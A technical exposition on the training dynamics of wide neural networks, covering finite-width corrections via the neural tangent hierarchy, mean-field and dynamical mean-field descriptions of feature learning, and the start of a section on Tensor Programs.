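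### Feature-learning limits start from zero

The theorem implies that any stable, nontrivial limit that learns features must start from the zero function. When training changes the hidden activations by order 1, the changes align with the output weights, so their $n$ contributions to the output add up. This sum stays bounded as $n$ grows only if each output weight is at most of order $1/n$. Before training, the same weights are independent of the activations, so the $n$ terms mostly cancel and the output is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, which tends to zero.

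The converse is false. With $r=\tfrac14$, the initial output also tends to zero, but the limit has a fixed kernel.

Yang and Hu also show that in a feature-learning limit the function at every training step is deterministic, so independently initialised networks trained on the same examples in the same order converge to the same function as the width grows. This removes both the Gaussian spread of the NTK ensemble and the remainder of the initial function that added to its error.

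We can therefore predict training from initialisation in this limit, without measuring the initial outputs, since they are always zero. But a calculation that starts from the known distribution of initial weights must track more than the outputs between steps. For one hidden layer, Yang and Hu track the joint distribution of each neuron's input and output weights.

### Why higher-order kernel descent is not a limit

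Yang and Hu also conclude that no parametrisation in their family has an infinite-width limit that adds to kernel descent terms in products of loss derivatives, such as $\chi_i\chi_j$, with coefficients fixed at initialisation. The Taylor expansion for a finite step suggests these terms as an improvement, and the resulting equation for the next outputs would still be a function-space description.

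An estimate of the terms' sizes suggests that no scaling with width $n$ keeps the quadratic term in the expansion of the network's output while removing the higher-order terms. If the hidden activations move by order $n^{-r}$ and the linear term changes the output by order 1, the quadratic term is at most of order $n^{-r}$, the cubic term at most of order $n^{-2r}$, and so on. For any positive $r$, all these corrections vanish as $n$ grows. At $r=0$, increasing the width suppresses none of them, and the activations at which the coefficients would be evaluated also change.

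The theorem shows that any such equation would have to describe a feature-learning limit. Ruling out that possibility relies on the informal argument about function space, so the theorem alone does not quite prove the claim.

Higher-order equations can still be accurate for networks of large but finite width. Yang and Hu discuss the neural tangent hierarchy, which Huang and Yau introduced in 2019 and which adds equations for how the kernel changes. These equations depend explicitly on the width $n$, and at any fixed training time their corrections to ordinary kernel descent vanish as $n$ tends to infinity. They describe how a finite network departs from its limit, whereas Yang and Hu's claim is about the infinite-width limit itself.

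## What extra quantities are needed at large but finite width?

Under NTK scaling, training slightly changes the kernel of a wide network. To calculate this change, we need to know how the kernel responds to each training example, which the outputs and the kernel do not determine. That response also changes during training, so we need another quantity to calculate its change, and so on without end. When the width $n$ is large, all but the first few of these quantities are negligible.

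### The rate of change of the kernel

Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output at $x$ with respect to the parameters, and $H(x)$ the matrix of its second derivatives. For the square loss with residuals $r_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dK_t(x,x')}{dt} = \nabla_\theta K_t(x,x')\cdot\frac{d\theta_t}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^m r_i\,O_3(x,x',x_i),$$

$$O_3(x,x',x'') = g(x')^\top H(x)\,g(x'') + g(x)^\top H(x')\,g(x'').$$

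Training on $x''$ moves the parameters along $g(x'')$, which changes the gradient at $x$ by an amount proportional to $H(x)\,g(x'')$. The inner product of this change with $g(x')$ gives its contribution to the change in the kernel. The second term is the corresponding contribution from the change in the gradient at $x'$.

The function $O_3$ depends on the parameters, so it changes too. Its rate of change contains a function of four inputs, $O_4$, built from first, second and third derivatives of the output. Each further step adds one more input and one higher derivative. With $O_1=f$ and $O_2=K$, the whole series is

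$$O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_{s+1}) = \nabla_\theta O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)\cdot g(x_{s+1}),$$

$$\frac{dO_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^m r_i\,O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x_i).$$

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, and Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived these equations at about the same time. Huang and Yau named the series the neural tangent hierarchy.

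The linear network $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt n$, trained on the input 1, is a simple example. Its kernel is $\lambda=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/n$, and differentiating gives

$$O_3=\frac{4f}{n},\qquad O_4=\frac{4\lambda}{n},\qquad O_5=\frac{16f}{n^2},\qquad O_6=\frac{16\lambda}{n^2}.$$

Every later function in the series is a multiple of $f$ or $\lambda$, so the series closes with these two variables, as it did for the same network in the catapult model. Most networks have no such relation, so each new function adds another variable.

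### Inputs without parameters

Bahri and colleagues call the hierarchy a function-space description because each $O_s$ is a function of inputs and time in which the parameters have been summed over. The hierarchy does not meet the stricter definition, which allows only the outputs to change, because the higher functions cannot in general be computed from $f$, and finding their initial values requires the derivatives of the network at $\theta_0$.

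No finite part of the series is closed in general either, because its last function always depends on the next one. The infinite series determines every time derivative of the outputs at the start of training, so it also determines the later outputs if a Taylor series in time can recover them. But a finite network has finitely many parameters, so the infinite series is a longer description than the parameters themselves. Bahri and colleagues compare the series to a hierarchy of equations for interacting particles in statistical physics, which also can't be truncated without an additional argument, and for neural networks that argument relies on large width.

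### Why the higher functions are small

The sizes are easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and the multiplier $1/\sqrt n$. The neurons share no parameters, so $O_s$ is a sum of $n$ separate terms, one for each neuron. Each term contains $s$ derivatives of the output, each with a factor of $1/\sqrt n$.

For even $s$, the terms have a nonzero average and add up to order $n\cdot n^{-s/2}$. For odd $s$, the sign of each term depends on the neuron's random output weight, so the terms mostly cancel and leave order $\sqrt n\cdot n^{-s/2}$. This gives:

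| Function | $K=O_2$ | $O_3$ | $O_4$ | $O_5$ | $O_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude | $1$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^2$ |

This pattern persists when the network trains for a fixed time. The signs in $O_3$ stop being random as the weights adapt to the data, but $O_3$ changes at a rate proportional to $O_4$, which is of order $1/n$. The kernel therefore changes by order $1/n$, as Lee and colleagues observed. This is smaller than the $1/\sqrt n$ bound they proved.

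For deep networks, Dyer and Gur-Ari propose a rule for averages, over random initial weights, of products of the output and its derivatives. The rule bounds how fast such an average shrinks with width, but doesn't give the constant factor. They derive it with Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise the terms of Gaussian integrals. They prove it for deep linear networks, for smooth networks with one hidden layer, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. In other cases it is a conjecture with good numerical support.

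The rule predicts that the average that sets the kernel's initial rate of change shrinks as $n^{-1}$. In one test, on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the fitted exponents were $-0.98$ for linear neurons, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for tanh. Some averages shrink faster than the rule requires. One involving third derivatives fell roughly as $n^{-2}$ in the linear and ReLU networks, although the rule guarantees only $n^{-1}$. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the method to networks with convolutions, skip connections and averaging over image positions.

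### Solving the equations to order 1/n

Since $O_5$ is of order $1/n^2$, we can hold $O_4$ at its initial value and still get the outputs right to order $1/n$. Dyer and Gur-Ari solve the remaining equations in turn, beginning with the highest-order one. They use the finite network's measured kernel $K_0$ as the initial kernel, so its difference from the infinite-width kernel needs no separate correction.

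The first steps can use the residuals from the frozen-kernel solution, because $O_3$ and $O_4$ already contain a factor of $1/n$ and correcting the residuals would matter only at order $1/n^2$. These residuals are $r_i=-\dot c_i$, where the coefficients $\mathbf c(t)=\mathbf K^{-1}(I-e^{-\mathbf Kt})(\mathbf y-\mathbf f_0)$ measure how far the linearised model has moved along each training gradient.

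**Third order.** Integrating the equation for $O_3$ gives

$$O_3(x,x',x_i;t) = O_3(x,x',x_i;0)+\sum_j c_j(t)\,O_4(x,x',x_i,x_j;0).$$

**Kernel.** Integrating once more gives the change in the kernel, $K^{(1)}_t$:

$$K^{(1)}_t(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(t)\,O_3(x,x',x_i;0)+\sum_{i,j}\Big(\int_0^t\dot c_i\,c_j\,dt'\Big)\,O_4(x,x',x_i,x_j;0).$$

The first sum is how much the kernel would change if its response to each example stayed fixed, and the second corrects for the change in that response.

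**Outputs.** On the training inputs, the new kernel changes the residuals, which now obey $d\mathbf r/dt=-(\mathbf K+\mathbf K^{(1)}_t)\mathbf r$. To order $1/n$, the solution is

$$\mathbf f_t = \mathbf y+e^{-\mathbf Kt}\mathbf r_0-\int_0^t e^{-\mathbf K(t-t')}\,\mathbf K^{(1)}_{t'}\,e^{-\mathbf Kt'}\,\mathbf r_0\,dt' .$$

The last term adds up the effects at time $t$ of errors in the frozen-kernel rates at all earlier times $t'$. Integrating the output equation with the corrected kernel and residuals gives the output for a new input.

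In the linear example with initial output 0, target $y$ and initial kernel $\lambda_0$, $O_3$ starts at zero and $O_4$ at $4\lambda_0/n$. The coefficient is $c(t)=(y/\lambda_0)(1-e^{-\lambda_0t})$, and the kernel correction is therefore

$$K^{(1)}_t=\frac{2y^2}{n\lambda_0}\big(1-e^{-\lambda_0t}\big)^2 .$$

It grows slowly at first, because the initial response $O_3$ is zero, and then levels off as the residual vanishes.

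The same happens in general if every eigenvalue of $\mathbf K$ is positive. In terms of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $\mathbf v_i$, the kernel correction tends to

$$K^{(1)}_\infty(x,x') = -\sum_i\frac{(\mathbf O_3\cdot\mathbf v_i)(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf r_0)}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i,j}\frac{(\mathbf v_i^\top\mathbf O_4\mathbf v_j)(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf r_0)(\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf r_0)}{\lambda_i(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)},$$

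where $\mathbf O_3$ and $\mathbf O_4$ are the initial functions with $x$ and $x'$ in the first two places and training inputs in the others. Late in training, the residuals decay as they would under a frozen kernel, but at the rates set by the effective kernel $K_0+K^{(1)}_\infty$. Kernel regression with the effective kernel does not generally give the final predictions, however, because much of the learning happens while the kernel is still changing. Bahri and colleagues describe this as "weak" feature learning, since the change is small compared with $K_0$.

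Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the formulas on individual networks with smooth neurons, trained on only 20 images of handwritten digits from two classes. For a randomly chosen output and kernel value, the predicted paths were very close to the real ones in wide networks and reasonably close at modest widths. With 2,000 images, the average change in the kernel after 1,024 steps fell as $1/n$. They left out ReLU networks, which they say behave more subtly, because the derivation differentiates the neurons repeatedly.

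Finite steps add corrections of the same order. If we expand the output after one step in powers of the learning rate $\eta$, the $\eta^2$ and $\eta^3$ terms are of order $1/n$, and the $\eta^4$ term is of order $1/n^2$. One can include these terms in the same way, as long as $\eta$ is below the threshold at which errors start to grow.

### What Huang and Yau proved

Dyer and Gur-Ari's solution relies on their conjecture and on exchanging the large-width limit with a Taylor series in time. Huang and Yau give a rigorous version for deep, fully connected networks trained by gradient flow on the square loss. They choose a level $p$, hold $O_p$ fixed, and solve the equations for the levels below it. Setting $p = 2$ gives the frozen kernel, and setting $p = 4$ holds the same function fixed as the calculation above.

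Their theorems assume:

- a fixed number of hidden layers, all of width $n$, with NTK-type scaling and random Gaussian initial weights;
- a smooth nonlinear function with bounded derivatives up to order $2p+1$, which includes tanh but not ReLU;
- training inputs of moderate length, any $2p+1$ of which are linearly independent by a fixed margin.

The last condition excludes repeated inputs, and with enough examples it also requires at least $2p+1$ input dimensions.

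With high probability over the initial weights, the kernel then changes at a rate of at most about $(1+t)/n$ up to a time of about $n^{p/(2p+2)}$, ignoring powers of $\log n$ in both estimates. Huang and Yau average the loss over the $m$ examples, so one unit of their time is $1/m$ of a unit in the equations above.

They also bound the error of cutting off the hierarchy. If $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, the distance between the true and approximate training outputs is at most of order

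$$\sqrt m\;\min\Big(t,\frac m\lambda\Big)\,\frac{(1+t)\,t^{p-1}}{n^{p/2}} .$$

At long times, raising the level by two multiplies the bound by about $t^2/n$. Higher levels therefore tighten the bound when $t$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, and $\sqrt n$ is also roughly the longest time the theorem covers.

The proof covers training until the network fits its data only if the network is very wide. Huang and Yau show that the training error decays exponentially if the width exceeds about $(m/\lambda)^3$, up to logarithmic factors, where earlier work had needed the fourth power of $m$. For $m=1,000$ examples and $\lambda=1$, this is a billion neurons per layer. At smaller widths, the approximation is guaranteed only for a time of at most about $\sqrt{\lambda n/m}$. With $n=10,000$ neurons per layer and the same data, that is about 3 in their units of time, while fitting the data takes a time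 of order 1,000. (These estimates set the unknown constants to 1.) The theorem establishes that the method is sound, but the evidence that it works at ordinary widths comes from experiments.

To predict the output at a new input, one solves for the training outputs and the functions $O_2,\dots,O_p$ on the training inputs, then solves the same equations with the new input as one of the arguments. This requires the initial values of the higher functions at the new input, in addition to the initial output and kernel values that the frozen-kernel calculation needs.

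### Depth

Huang and Yau expect greater depth to improve the approximation, because each layer adds a nonnegative part to the kernel and can raise its smallest eigenvalue. But they treat the depth as a constant and don't track how the other factors in their bounds depend on it. Li, Luo and Yip (2020) state in *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy (NTH)* that the required width grows exponentially with the number of layers $L$.

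Li and colleagues apply the hierarchy to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A width of order $m^3L^2$ is then enough. With 30 layers, $L^2$ is 900, while $2^L$ is about a billion. They take this as strong evidence that skip connections explain the success of residual networks. However, they are comparing widths that are sufficient for two proofs, and their network also divides each layer's correction by $L$, which limits how much any one layer changes the signal.

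Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, treat depth as part of the expansion. They borrow the idea of an effective theory from physics, where a few large-scale quantities can describe a system with very many components. In place of $O_3$ and $O_4$, they use the differential of the NTK, or dNTK, and the second-order ddNTKs. The dNTK is one of the two terms that make up $O_3$,

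$$\mathrm{dNTK}(x;x',x'') = g(x')^\top H(x)\,g(x''),$$

and the ddNTKs are similarly the parts of $O_4$. Keeping the parts separate is useful for finite steps, since the $\eta^2$ term in the output contains the dNTK by itself. The dNTK is zero in a network with a single layer of weights, because the output is then linear in them. It becomes nonzero with the second layer and grows as more layers are added.

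This growth makes the ratio $L/n$ the natural expansion parameter. In the Les Houches lectures, Hanin gives the result at the end of training as the frozen-kernel answer plus a correction of order $L/n$, with errors of order $(L/n)^2$. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the correction is about 0.01 and the errors are about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. If $L/n$ is of order 1, every term matters and the expansion is useless, so the theory is most informative when the ratio is small but not negligible. Making a deep network wider can remove the correction, but Seleznova and Kutyniok note that the infinite-width kernel stops depending on the data as depth increases.

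One can also calculate the typical initial values of the higher functions without sampling a network. Roberts and Yaida derive layer-to-layer recursions for them, but the algebra is long. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, simplify it with diagram rules for the NTK, the dNTK and the ddNTKs. They also wrote what they believe is the first program to compute the $1/n$ corrections to the initial kernel for arbitrary inputs. Its results matched averages over randomly initialised networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, they prove that the average of $K_0(x,x)$ has no finite-width correction, although its value still varies between initialisations. The numerical tests cover only initialisation, so they do not establish that the $1/n$ expansion predicts training at a width of 20.

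### The size of the extra state

With $m$ training examples, the kernel has $m^2$ values, $O_3$ has $m^3$ and $O_4$ has $m^4$. (Both are symmetric in their first two inputs, which saves about half.) At four bytes per value, the storage is:

| Training examples | $K_0$ | $O_3$ | $O_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 kB | 32 kB | 640 kB |
| 1,000 | 4 MB | 4 GB | 4 TB |
| 50,000 | 10 GB | 500 TB | 25 million TB |

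A network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on small images, has about four million parameters, which take up 16 MB. For 1,000 examples, $O_3$ alone is 250 times as large. The hierarchy removes the parameters from the equations but replaces them with many more numbers, unless the dataset is very small.

At order $1/n$, time enters only through the $m$ coefficients $c_i(t)$ and the $m^2$ integrals of $\dot c_ic_j$, all of which follow from the frozen-kernel solution. $O_3$ need not be stored in full, because standard software can directly compute the sum $\sum_ic_iO_3(x,x',x_i)$, which is the rate at which the kernel changes as the parameters move along $\sum_ic_i\,g(x_i)$. This saves memory but requires the initial parameters, so the description is no longer purely in terms of inputs.

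### Where the expansion fails

The linear network shows how the expansion fails, because its final kernel is known exactly. Starting from an output of 0 and a kernel of 2, it ends at $2\sqrt{1+y^2/n}$. Expanding the square root in powers of $1/n$ gives:

| $y^2/n$ | Exact final kernel | To order $1/n$ | To order $1/n^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 |
| 0.25 | 2.236 | 2.250 | 2.234 |
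| 1 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 6.63 | 12.0 | −13.0 |

When $y^2/n$ is 10, adding the second correction makes the kernel negative, which is impossible because the kernel is the squared length of a gradient. The series converges only for $y^2/n$ up to 1, so adding more terms doesn't help at larger values.

The important quantity is therefore the required change in the output relative to $\sqrt n$, not the width alone. Mean-field scaling multiplies the output by an extra factor of $1/\sqrt n$, which is equivalent to making the target $\sqrt n$ times as large. The ratio then stays at $y^2$ at any width, and all orders of the hierarchy contribute. A learning rate above the stability threshold causes the same problem because the residual grows to order $\sqrt n$ before it shrinks.

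The approximation is also less accurate when the initial error includes patterns that training removes slowly, which are those with small kernel eigenvalues. The formula for $K^{(1)}_\infty$ divides by these eigenvalues, so the correction can be large even if $O_3$ and $O_4$ are small. With cross-entropy, the parameters keep moving, so the kernel correction may not level off.

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* compares a closely related expansion with trained networks. Its networks divide an NTK-scaled output by $\gamma_0\sqrt n$, where the adjustable constant $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning, and the learning rate is adjusted to match. The expansion is in powers of $\gamma_0^2$ at infinite width, and its first correction changes the kernel by a relative amount proportional to $\gamma_0^2L$. For the one-hidden-layer linear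 network above, $\gamma_0^2y^2$ replaces $y^2/n$.

The test used a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples. When $\gamma_0$ was close to zero, the first-order theory agreed with the trained network. At $\gamma_0=1$, it matched neither the loss nor the hidden-layer kernels, although a self-consistent theory that does not expand in $\gamma_0$ remained accurate. This failure is not evidence against the $1/n$ expansion for ordinary NTK scaling, because that scaling corresponds to a much smaller $\gamma_0$ at this width, $1/\sqrt{1000}$ or about 0.03. The estimated relative change in the kernel, $\gamma_0^2L$, is then about 0.005, compared with 5 at $\gamma_0=1$.

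## What must be tracked when a very wide network learns features?

When an infinitely wide network learns features, its kernel changes by order 1, so small corrections to a frozen kernel don't describe its training. The neurons of a layer start as independent draws from one distribution and all follow the same update rule, so at large width, averages over the layer stay predictable. We can therefore track the statistics of a typical neuron instead of every weight. The number of statistics needed depends on the architecture.

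### A linear network and four numbers

Return to the linear mean-field network $f(x)=\frac1n\sum_j v_ju_jx$, with both layers training on the input 1. With loss derivative $\chi$ and learning rate $\eta n$, one step changes each neuron by

$$u_j \leftarrow u_j-\eta\chi\,v_j, \qquad v_j\leftarrow v_j-\eta\chi\,u_j .$$

Every neuron follows the same linear rule. After any number of steps, its weights are therefore the same combination of its own initial weights $u_0$ and $v_0$ as for every other neuron:

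$$u=Au_0+Bv_0, \qquad v=Cu_0+Dv_0 .$$

Training starts from $A=D=1$ and $B=C=0$. At infinite width, the averages of $u_0^2$ and $v_0^2$ are 1 and the average of $u_0v_0$ is 0, so the output on the training input and the kernel are

$$f=AC+BD, \qquad q=A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2 .$$

The update rule for the weights gives one for the coefficients:

$$(A,B)\leftarrow(A,B)-\eta\chi\,(C,D), \qquad (C,D)\leftarrow(C,D)-\eta\chi\,(A,B).$$

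Since $\chi$ depends only on $f$, the four numbers form a closed description, which Yang and Hu derive as a special case of their general method. With the square loss, a target of 1 and $\eta=0.1$, the first steps are:

| Step | $A=D$ | $B=C$ | $f$ | Kernel | $f$ with a frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.008 | 0.18 | 0.363 | 2.10 | 0.36 |
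| 3 | 1.019 | 0.244 | 0.498 | 2.20 | 0.488 |

Here $A=D$ and $B=C$ throughout, so two numbers would do, which is why the pair $(f,q)$ was enough for this network earlier.

The formula $AC+BD$ is also the output of a linear network that has two hidden neurons, with input weights $A$ and $B$ and output weights $C$ and $D$. The update rule is ordinary gradient descent on that small network, so the infinitely wide network trains exactly like a two-neuron network with a particular non-random initialization. Yang and Hu extend this to $d$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, where $d+d_{\text{out}}$ hidden neurons are enough. For images with 784 pixels and 10 classes, that is 794 neurons and about 630,000 weights.

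### Nonlinear neurons and the mean-field equation

With a nonlinear function $\phi$, the neurons no longer share one set of coefficients, because each neuron's movement depends on its own slope. Under gradient flow with the square loss, a neuron with input weights $u$ and output weight $v$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\sum_i r_i\,v\,\phi'(u\cdot x_i)\,x_i, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-\sum_i r_i\,\phi(u\cdot x_i).$$

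The residuals $r_i$ are the same for all neurons, and they are the only way in which one neuron affects another. It is therefore enough to know what fraction of the neurons has which weights. Let $\rho_t(u,v)$ be the density of neurons at $(u,v)$. The output is an average over this density, and the density changes like that of particles carried along by a flow:

$$f_t(x)=\int v\,\phi(u\cdot x)\,\rho_t(u,v)\,du\,dv, \qquad \frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t\sum_i r_i(t)\,\nabla\big[v\,\phi(u\cdot x_i)\big]\Big).$$

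The derivatives $\nabla$ are with respect to $u$ and $v$. This is the mean-field equation, and $\rho_t$ is a closed description. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits the limit to four 2018 papers, by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

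*On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna, 2022) describes the equation as a Wasserstein gradient flow. The distribution of neurons changes in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, where the distance between two distributions depends on how far the neurons must move to turn one into the other.

The equation also holds at finite width, where $\rho_t$ consists of $n$ point masses and is the parameter list without the order of the neurons. At infinite width, the starting distribution is known, so every random initialisation leads to the same $\rho_t$.

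Replacing the density with a few of its moments, such as the averages of $u^2$ and $uv$, works for the linear network but not in general. For example, take $\phi(z)=z^2$, with input 1, target 1 and a single step at $\eta=0.1$. The step moves a neuron from $(u,v)$ to $(u+0.2uv,\;v+0.1u^2)$. Averaging over Gaussian initial weights, the output rises from 0 to 0.712 and the kernel from 7 to 9.80. Calculating either new value requires moments of higher order than the initial output does. After $t$ steps, the weights are polynomials of degree $2^t$ in the initial weights, and the output is the average of a polynomial of degree $3\cdot2^t$, which is 3,072 after ten steps. Each step brings in higher moments, so no finite list of them is enough for every step.

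We can also store the information in $\rho_t$ as the history of the residuals. A neuron's path depends only on its initial weights and the residuals so far, so we can recover $\rho_t$ at any time by drawing initial weights at random and following the neurons through that history. Given the known initial distribution, the full history of the training outputs is therefore a closed description, although the current outputs alone are not.

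### Two signals for each neuron in a deep network

In a deeper network, each neuron in a middle layer has $n$ incoming weights, so a distribution over its weights is no longer useful. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan instead track each neuron's preactivation $h$ and back-propagated gradient $g$ for each input. The preactivation is the weighted sum that enters the nonlinear function, and the gradient is the rescaled sensitivity of the network's output to that sum. They use dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from the physics of large disordered systems in which one typical unit responds to averages over all units, and its own statistics must reproduce those averages.

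The networks have $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, with

$$h^1=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}W^0x, \qquad h^{\ell+1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}W^\ell\phi(h^\ell), \qquad f=\frac{1}{\gamma_0n}\,w^L\cdot\phi(h^L).$$

All the weights start as standard Gaussian numbers, and the learning rate is $\gamma_0^2n$. Setting $\gamma_0$, the strength of feature learning, to 0 gives the frozen kernel, and setting it to 1 gives the same training as μP. The gradient signal passes down through the transposed weights:

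$$g^\ell=\phi'(h^\ell)\,z^\ell, \qquad z^\ell=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,(W^\ell)^\top g^{\ell+1}.$$

Averaging over the neurons of a layer gives a feature kernel and a gradient kernel, each comparing two inputs at two training times:

$$\Phi^\ell(x,t;x',s)=\frac1n\,\phi(h^\ell_t(x))\cdot\phi(h^\ell_s(x')), \qquad G^\ell(x,t;x',s)=\frac1n\,g^\ell_t(x)\cdot g^\ell_s(x').$$

Together they determine the NTK. Because a weight's derivative is an activation times a gradient signal, each layer of weights contributes a product of two kernels:

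$$K_t(x,x')=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}G^{\ell+1}(x,t;x',t)\,\Phi^\ell(x,t;x',t).$$

Here $\Phi^0=x\cdot x'/d$ and $G^{L+1}=1$. With one hidden layer, the two terms are the contributions of the input and output weights that we computed at the start, up to the scaling of the inputs.

It remains to find out how $h$ and $g$ change. Gradient flow adds to each weight matrix a sum of products of past signals:

$$W^\ell_t=W^\ell_0-\frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt n}\int_0^t\sum_i r_i(s)\,g^{\ell+1}_s(x_i)\,\phi(h^\ell_s(x_i))^\top ds .$$

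Multiplying by the current activations turns the products of activations into values of $\Phi^\ell$:

$$h^{\ell+1}_t(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}W^\ell_0\,\phi(h^\ell_t(x))-\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_i r_i(s)\,\Phi^\ell(x,t;x_i,s)\,g^{\ell+1}_s(x_i)\,ds .$$

The learned part of the weights no longer appears in this term, which contains only kernels, residuals and past gradients. The other term still contains the initial matrix $W^\ell_0$, which takes more care to eliminate.

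### Why reusing the initial weights creates memory

When the activations are independent of $W^\ell_0$, each entry of $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}W^\ell_0\phi(h^\ell_t)$ is a sum of many independent terms and therefore Gaussian. The activations are independent of $W^\ell_0$ at initialisation but not afterwards, because the backward pass uses $(W^\ell_0)^\top$ to compute the update to the lower layer. The next forward pass then multiplies the resulting activations by $W^\ell_0$.

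Yang and Hu isolate the effect with a linear example. Let $W$ have independent entries of variance $1/n$, and suppose that a training step adds $W^\top z$ to the lower activations, where $z$ is a gradient in the layer above. The next forward pass contains $WW^\top z$, whose entry for neuron $j$ is

$$(WW^\top z)_j=z_j\sum_kW_{jk}^2+\sum_k\sum_{i\ne j}W_{jk}W_{ik}\,z_i .$$

The double sum behaves like fresh Gaussian noise, but the sum of squares $\sum_k W_{jk}^2$ tends to 1, so neuron $j$ receives a copy of its own earlier gradient. For $n=10{,}000$, the sum of squares is 1 to within about 0.014. If the backward pass used an independent matrix $\widetilde W$ instead of $W^\top$, the corresponding sum $\sum_k W_{jk}\widetilde W_{kj}$ would be about 0.01 in size, and the copy would vanish as the width grows.

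In a nonlinear network, the strength of the returning signal depends on how strongly the neurons in between respond. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe this with two response functions. $A^\ell(x,t;x',s)$ measures how much a typical activation in layer $\ell$ at time $t$ changes if one disturbs the random part of its backward signal at an earlier time $s$. $B^\ell$ does the same for the gradients in layer $\ell+1$ and the random part of their forward signal. The equations for a typical neuron are then

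$$h^\ell_t(x)=\xi^\ell_t(x)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_i\Big[A^{\ell-1}(x,t;x_i,s)-r_i(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}(x,t;x_i,s)\Big]g^\ell_s(x_i)\,ds,$$

$$z^\ell_t(x)=\zeta^\ell_t(x)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_i\Big[B^{\ell}(x,t;x_i,s)-r_i(s)\,G^{\ell+1}(x,t;x_i,s)\Big]\phi(h^\ell_s(x_i))\,ds .$$

The random parts $\xi^\ell$ and $\zeta^\ell$ are independent, mean-zero Gaussian processes with covariances $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ and $G^{\ell+1}$. The terms with residuals come from learned changes in the weights, and the terms with $A$ and $B$ come from the reuse of the initial weights.

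In these equations, a neuron's signal at time $t$ depends on its signals at all earlier times. Even $\xi^\ell_t$ is correlated with its own past values. A closed description therefore needs the kernels for all pairs of times up to $t$, not just the kernels at time $t$. A network with one hidden layer is an exception. Its $\xi$ and $\zeta$ come directly from the neuron's initial weights and stay constant, and $A$ and $B$ drop out. The kernels at equal times are then enough to compute the outputs.

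Setting $A=B=0$ makes the calculation much easier, and earlier work on lazy networks did so. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that this approximation is accurate early in training or for small $\gamma_0$. In a linear network with five hidden layers and $\gamma_0=1.5$, it underestimated how much the feature kernels changed.

### Solving the equations

The kernels determine the distribution of $h$ and $g$, and that distribution determines the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore alternate between the two:

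1. Guess the kernels and response functions in every layer, for all pairs of training inputs and times.
2. Compute the NTK from $\Phi$ and $G$, and solve the output equation for the residuals.
3. Draw many sample paths of $\xi$ and $\zeta$ from Gaussian processes with the current covariances.
4. Solve the equations for $h$ and $z$ along each path.
5. Average over the samples to get new kernels, and average the derivatives of the signals to get new response functions.
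6. Move the old estimates part of the way towards the new ones, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

The procedure solves for the whole training run at once instead of following it forward in time, and each round revises the entire history. A network with three hidden layers took about 15 rounds.

One test of the theory used tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images. At a width of 2,500, the loss curves, preactivation distributions and final kernels all matched the theory. The kernels already matched almost perfectly at a width of about 500.

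The theory also implies that very wide networks of different widths should train alike if they have the same $\gamma_0$. This held approximately for convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, although the kernels of deeper layers differed more between widths. A larger $\gamma_0$, which makes the kernel change more during training, made training faster. However, it hardly affected the final test accuracy of the deepest of these networks.

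The derivation uses physics methods that are not fully rigorous. It also fixes the number of examples and the training time before taking the width to infinity, so it does not cover a catapult.

### Tensor Programs and the cost of an exact answer

Yang and Hu reach the same limit at $\gamma_0=1$ by a rigorous route. They write the whole training run, including every forward and backward pass, as a Tensor Program. This is a sequence of three kinds of operation on vectors of length $n$:

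- multiplying a vector by a random Gaussian matrix or its transpose;
- applying a function to each coordinate of one or more vectors;
- averaging such a function over the coordinates to get a single number.

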